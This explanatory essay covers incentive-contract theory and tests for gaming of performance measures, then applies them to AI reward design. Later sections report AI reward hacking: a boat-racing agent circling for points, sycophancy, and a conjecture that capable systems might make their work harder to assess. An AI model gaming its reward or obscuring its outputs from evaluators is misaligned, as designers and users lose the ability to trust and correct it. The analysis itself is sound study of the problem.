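The angle does not reflect how hard each task is. Suppose drilling in the example is four times as hard for the teacher as the same amount of real teaching. A risk-neutral teacher then does less of it, the best piece rate is 0.8, and the contract achieves 40 per cent of the first-best surplus. If drilling is a quarter as hard as teaching, the best rate is 0.2 and the share is 10 per cent. The test and the angle of 60 degrees are the same in both cases. A school might therefore gain a good deal from making drilling harder, for instance by changing the question formats every year.

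In *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, Schnedler (2008) proved that when agents are risk-averse, a perfectly aligned measure is guaranteed to be the best of those with the same signal-to-noise ratio, whatever the principal values, only if all tasks are equally hard for the agent and do not interact. Otherwise, the best measure is "tilted toward tasks that the agent finds easy".

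The tilt can be extreme. Suppose a unit of effort on the first task is worth nine times as much as one on the second but is 100 times as costly. If the agent's risk aversion equals the signal-to-noise ratio, the best measure gives the second task more than five times the weight of the first and is at an angle of about 74 degrees to true value.

The reason is that a risk-averse agent needs insurance. An agent responds more to a reward for an easy task, so the principal can get more effort while exposing the agent to the same risk. This benefit can outweigh the loss from directing effort to the wrong tasks. A risk-neutral agent needs no insurance, so a perfectly aligned measure achieves the first-best outcome however hard each task is.

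Budde's 2006 paper gives an example in which the tasks interact. Only the first task has value, but the cost of effort is a₁² + a₂² − a₁a₂, so some effort on the second task makes the first easier. The aligned measure records only the first task, with a noise variance of 1. The distorted measure rewards both tasks equally, with a noise variance of 2. The two have the same signal-to-noise ratio, and the squared cosine is 1 for the aligned measure and 1/2 for the distorted one. Yet the distorted measure produces more surplus if the agent's risk aversion, r, is above 2.

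The example disproves the general rule, but a principal who followed the rule here would lose little. When r is 2, each measure achieves only a quarter of the first-best surplus, and at higher values of r the distorted measure produces at most 12.5 per cent more surplus than the aligned one.

The squared cosine also understates how well the distorted measure works with a risk-neutral agent, who would achieve 3/4 of the first-best surplus under it. The first-best efforts in this example are 2/3 on the first task and 1/3 on the second. Some effort on the worthless task is therefore useful, which makes rewarding it less harmful.

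Budde repaired the index by comparing the efforts that a measure produces with the first-best efforts, instead of comparing g with f. If the cost of effort is a·Ka, where K is a matrix of cost coefficients, the corrected index is

(f·K⁻¹g)² / ((f·K⁻¹f)(g·K⁻¹g))

First-best efforts are proportional to K⁻¹f, and efforts under the contract are proportional to K⁻¹g. The index equals 3/4 in the example. Budde describes it as the squared cosine of the angle between the two lists of efforts, but this is true only if the angle is weighted by the costs in K. The squared cosine of the ordinary, unweighted angle is 0.9.

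If the tasks do not interact, the correction is to divide each task's entries in f and g by the square root of its relative cost and then calculate the cosine as before. Budde shows that if they do interact, one can redefine the tasks so that the ordinary cosine works again. But some of the new tasks then involve negative amounts of the old ones, which makes them hard to interpret.

Schnedler makes a similar correction to the signal-to-noise ratio, replacing |g|² with a version that accounts for costs. Among measures with the same corrected ratio, an aligned measure is again best. Both corrections require the principal to know how hard the agent finds each task. As Schnedler points out, usually only the agent knows this, and an agent who expects it to affect the contract has reason to misrepresent it.

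## Goodhart's law and misspecified rewards in AI

Baker's models offer an explanation for Goodhart's law. As in the drilling example, paying on a measure leads agents to raise it in ways that add little or no true value. If every teacher drills equally, all scores rise by the same amount and rank teachers as well as before, but if some drill more than others, the correlation between scores and good teaching falls. Suppose differences in teaching have a variance of 1 and luck on the test adds 0.25, so the correlation is 0.89. If a bonus leads to drilling that varies independently between teachers and adds another 1 to the variance of scores, the correlation drops to 0.67.

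### Tests on real organisations

Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, turned this prediction into a test. They checked whether a measure became less closely associated with an organisation's true goal after the organisation began rewarding the measure. Researchers can use the test without knowing how agents game the measure, but it misses gaming that raises every score equally.

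A version of the test based on covariance is used to detect gaming specifically. In the underlying model, productive effort raises both the measure and true value, even if agents supply it in the wrong amounts, while gaming raises the measure but reduces true value. *The Degradation of Distorted Performance Measures* (Sloof and van Praag, 2008) also sets out this model. If incentives have not weakened overall, a fall in the covariance between the measure and true value therefore points to gaming.

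Courty and Marschke applied the test to agencies that ran job training under the US Job Training Partnership Act and earned extra funds by meeting targets for participants' employment and wages. They compared the periods before and after the government began measuring these outcomes three months after participants left the programme. They found evidence consistent with distortion, but Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, describe the support as weak.

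The evidence of gaming at the same agencies is clearer. Courty and Marschke summarise it in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards*, a 2011 volume edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues. An agency could report a participant's employment status at any time in the 90 days after training ended. Agencies tended to report people with jobs quickly and to wait for the others to find work. This raised the measured employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 per cent without improving the training.

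Agencies also behaved like Holmström's salesperson with a monthly target. Near the end of the year, those far above or far below their target reported unemployed participants sooner than those close to it. Training raised earnings less at agencies that shifted their reporting more, which suggests that the shifting was more than bookkeeping. Badly run agencies may have both gamed more and trained people less well, but earnings gains were also smaller for people trained in June, when agencies were busy managing their year-end figures.

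Officials also misjudged the reward for low costs, which they dropped because they believed it discouraged longer training. Agencies then offered more classroom vocational training, which was the longest and most expensive of the main kinds but raised earnings the least. Rewarding low costs had apparently led agencies to favor training that raised earnings more.

Sloof and van Praag applied the test to Economic Value Added (EVA), a company's operating profit after tax minus a charge for the capital it uses. They identified 67 companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had begun paying executives on changes in EVA, mostly in the mid-1990s. They measured true value by shareholders' return relative to the stock market. They had enough data to match 34 of the 67 companies with others of similar size in the same industry that did not use EVA or a similar measure.

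At the companies that adopted EVA, the average correlation between changes in EVA and shareholder return fell from 0.295 over the eight years before adoption to 0.070 over the eight years after. At the matched companies, it rose slightly, from 0.012 to 0.104. The difference between the two changes is −0.317.

However, the adopters had started with an unusually high correlation, which may be why they chose EVA. Unusually high correlations tend to fall later even without gaming. Sloof and van Praag therefore made a second comparison, using 31 pairs of companies whose correlations had been similar before adoption.

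| Companies matched on | Years before and after | Change at adopters | Change at others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and size | 8 | −0.225 | +0.092 | −0.317 |
| Industry and size | 10 | −0.193 | +0.049 | −0.241 |
| Earlier correlation | 8 | −0.226 | −0.062 | −0.164 |
| Earlier correlation | 10 | −0.211 | −0.119 | −0.093 |

The differences in the second comparison are about half as large or less, and the ten-year difference is not statistically significant. This is moderate evidence that EVA is distorted. The evidence of gaming is weaker. Covariance fell at the adopters relative to the other companies in all four comparisons, but more than three-quarters of each gap came from a rise at the other companies, which the theory does not explain. Sloof and van Praag point out that EVA may still be better than the alternatives, since their test does not measure how much value is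 lost to the distortion.

Another way to test the theory is to ask whether firms follow its advice. For *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2007) surveyed owners and managers of American car dealerships and received 1,057 replies from 326 dealerships. Their main prediction in an earlier version of the paper (2004), taken from Baker's 2002 formula, was that the more distorted a measure is, the less weight it should have. They judged distortion by asking managers whether a measure encouraged a short-term focus and whether it encouraged cooperation.

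Dealerships put the most weight on the measures with the best properties. Many also paid a second or third bonus, which tended to be larger when its measure was better than the main one, for example because it was less distorted. No dealership in the sample paid a formula bonus on customer satisfaction, which a salesperson could raise by giving discounts. Dealerships left rewards for customer satisfaction to supervisors' judgement.

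These results fit the theory, but they rest on managers' opinions of the measures that determined their own bonuses. Managers might well rate a measure more highly if it pays them well. The survey also covered only measures that dealerships were using, so it provides little evidence about those they had rejected.

### From contracts to rewards

Designers of AI systems face a similar problem when they use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some behaviours more than others. A reward function specifies how much reward each action earns in each situation. When designers cannot write a suitable function by hand, they often train a reward model, a second AI system that learns from examples to predict which outputs people prefer. Reward hacking occurs when the system being trained earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted.

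In 2016, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to circle around targets that gave points and never finished the race.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared such reward functions to incomplete contracts, which fail to specify what should happen in every situation. Contracts are incomplete partly because people cannot foresee everything, drafting is costly, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Reward functions have similar gaps because designers also lack foresight and time, and do not know how to make a system learn some of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best imperfect reward, as economists look for the best imperfect contract.

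Holmström and Milgrom's theory and the car-repair example from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's 1994 paper have been applied to AI. Designers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for being considerate to other drivers. They may do better to reward speed less than they could, so that the car does not sacrifice consideration for speed.

### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, developed this comparison into a formal model, citing both Holmström and Milgrom and Baker's 1992 paper. Their main result starts from four axioms:

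- the quality of an AI system's work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and brevity;
- the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does;
- the system responds to the evaluation;
- the system has a limited amount of effort, such as computation, to divide between the dimensions.

Wang and Huang also assume that the system acts as if it cares partly about the evaluation and partly about true value. If a dimension has a true weight of wᵢ and the evaluation gives it a weight of rᵢ, its effective weight is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation drives behaviour. A dimension outside the evaluation has rᵢ = 0, so its effective weight is only (1 − λ)wᵢ. They prove that such a system never puts too much effort into the dimensions outside the evaluation, usually puts in too little, and always produces less true value than it could.

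Suppose two dimensions each have a true weight of 1, but the evaluation covers only the first. If r₁ is 1 and λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. If output on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, the system divides its effort 80/20 instead of 50/50. True value falls about 5 per cent, from 1.414 to 1.342.

The remaining share of true value, 0.949, is the cosine of the angle between the true weights (1, 1) and the effective weights (1, 0.5). With square-root output this holds for any weights, so Baker's 2002 index, which is the same cosine, also applies here. In Baker's model the share is the cosine squared, because a distorted measure misdirects effort and also makes it best to ask for less effort, and each effect contributes one factor of the cosine. Here total effort is fixed, so only the first effect applies.

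Wang and Huang's own distortion index is a dimension's effective weight divided by its true weight, which gives 1 and 0.5 in this example. They suggest calculating it before releasing a system. Designers can find rᵢ by calculating how a reward model's score changes with each dimension, and can estimate wᵢ by asking experts or users. If a reward model gives too much weight to pleasing users, for example, designers could use the index to predict sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

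The index is useful for comparing dimensions. Effort is limited, so whether a dimension receives too much or too little depends on how its index compares with the others. Wang and Huang are therefore mistaken in saying that an evaluated dimension with an index below 1 receives too little effort. If r₁ is 0.5 in the example, the first dimension has an index of 0.75 but receives 69 per cent of the effort, well above the ideal 50 per cent.

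### Is distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang present reward hacking as unavoidable under any finite evaluation. In Baker's 2002 model, however, a single measure causes no distortion if g is proportional to f, meaning that it rewards every task in the right proportions. Similarly, in the example above, if the evaluation is one score equal to the sum of the two outputs, the system divides its effort 50/50 for any value of λ.

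A single score proportional to true value has one dimension while quality has two, so it satisfies the axiom about finite evaluation. The proof does not cover this score, because the formula for effective weights assumes that the evaluation omits some dimensions entirely. Wang and Huang do consider an evaluator that gives one overall score, but they argue that it can guide the system in only one direction and leaves all others uncontrolled. One direction is enough, however, if it is the right one. Their section on robustness covers nonlinear objectives and related dimensions, but not a score of this kind.

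In practice, people overlook errors and disagree about what matters, so an evaluator is unlikely to weight everything correctly. Some distortion is therefore likely in most complex tasks, but it does not follow from the evaluation being finite.

Wang and Huang also argue that reward hacking gets worse without limit as a system gains more tools, such as a web browser or a calendar. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while the budget for evaluation usually grows more slowly. Their model does not support this conclusion in general. Suppose every pair of tools adds one dimension, designers can evaluate five dimensions per tool, and everything else is as in the example:

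| Tools | Dimensions | Dimensions evaluated | True value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

The loss shrinks again because a system with almost no evaluation mostly follows its own priorities, which the model assumes to be right. The argument would be stronger for a system whose own priorities were also wrong. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work.

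### What corresponds to the piece rate

In Baker's models, the best piece rate balances the value of extra effort against the agent's cost of effort. An AI system in training receives no wage and does not dislike effort. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which behaviour gets the most reward.

In Wang and Huang's model, λ is the closest equivalent of b, Baker's piece rate. In the two-dimension example, nothing is lost when λ is 0, but when λ is 1 the system puts all its effort into the first dimension and true value falls by 29 per cent. Evaluation can only reduce true value here because the system already has the right priorities and a fixed amount of effort, whereas Baker's agent makes no effort without a piece rate.

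Designers often penalize a system for departing from its starting model, to keep it from changing too much. Weakening this penalty is another equivalent of raising the piece rate in Baker's model. Let x be the list of changes in behaviour, and suppose the changes add g·x to the reward while the designers subtract a penalty of β|x|²/2. The system earns the most with x = g/β, which matches the agent's choice of a = bg in Baker's model, with 1/β in place of the piece rate b.

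Unlike the agent's effort, which is a real loss, the penalty is only a number in the training process. A system that learned to drill for a test would waste nothing of value unless the drilling displaced real teaching. If the changes add f·x to true value and the angle between f and g is less than 90 degrees, weakening the penalty always increases true value.

There is a best penalty if departures from the starting model also cause harm that the reward leaves out. If this harm is |x|²/2, the problem is the same as Baker's with a risk-neutral agent, and the best value of 1/β is f·g/|g|². For the f and g in the drilling example, this value is 1/2, so the penalty should be twice the actual harm. Designers can therefore use Baker's formula to help choose the penalty, but only if they know how much harm the changes do.

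The amount of optimisation could also correspond to b. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model more optimisation as raising the minimum score an outcome needs to be kept. The score is the true goal plus an error. Suppose the goal and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1 respectively. As the threshold rises, the average value of the goal among the outcomes kept increases by about 0.8 per unit of threshold, even though the correlation between score and goal among them approaches zero. A falling correlation therefore does not prove that further optimisation is harmful.

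The result is very different in their other main example, where extreme errors are much more common and large errors tend to accompany low true value. The highest scores then come mostly from errors, and the average value of the goal falls towards zero, its minimum. So whether to stop optimising early depends on how errors behave at extreme scores that designers may not have seen before.

A penalty may not solve this problem. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite an earlier result about the penalty based on KL divergence, a common measure of how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. According to that result, if extreme rewards are common enough, there is always some behaviour that earns an arbitrarily high reward with a small penalty but has low true value. The penalty therefore does not rule out such behaviour, though training may not find it.

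### How training differs from a contract

A contract changes what an agent earns without changing what the agent wants, so employees have no reason to pursue a bonus once the firm abolishes it. Training changes the AI system itself, so behaviour it learned from a bad reward can continue after the rewards stop. In this respect, training is more like choosing an employee, as in Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model of hiring a manager with different priorities.

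Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI system, unlike an employee, starts with no interests of its own, and its designers choose its goal. A conflict arises only if the reward the designers specify differs from what they want. Giving the system the true human objective would be the equivalent of selling the job to a risk-neutral agent, but designers do not know how to specify that objective.

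AI designers may not even know f, which is what people actually value. Baker's principal, by contrast, knows enough about the agent's marginal products to calculate the best piece rate. Designers can often study g directly by examining the reward model in detail, but this does not tell them what people value. The job-training officials had the same difficulty when they dropped their cost measure.

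Human agents also fill gaps in a contract with what they know about law and custom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker paid only to move boxes, who will still walk around a vase in the way, whereas a robot with the same reward will knock it over. They argue that AI systems will need a similar ability to consult human norms. In Wang and Huang's model, the weight (1 − λ)wᵢ could represent norms that a system has already absorbed.

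In Baker's models g is fixed, but a capable AI system might be able to change how well people can evaluate its work. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of capability, a system would gain more from making its outputs harder to assess than from improving them. Further increases in capability could then reduce true value. Their argument is only partial, and it assumes that evaluation does not improve as systems become more capable.
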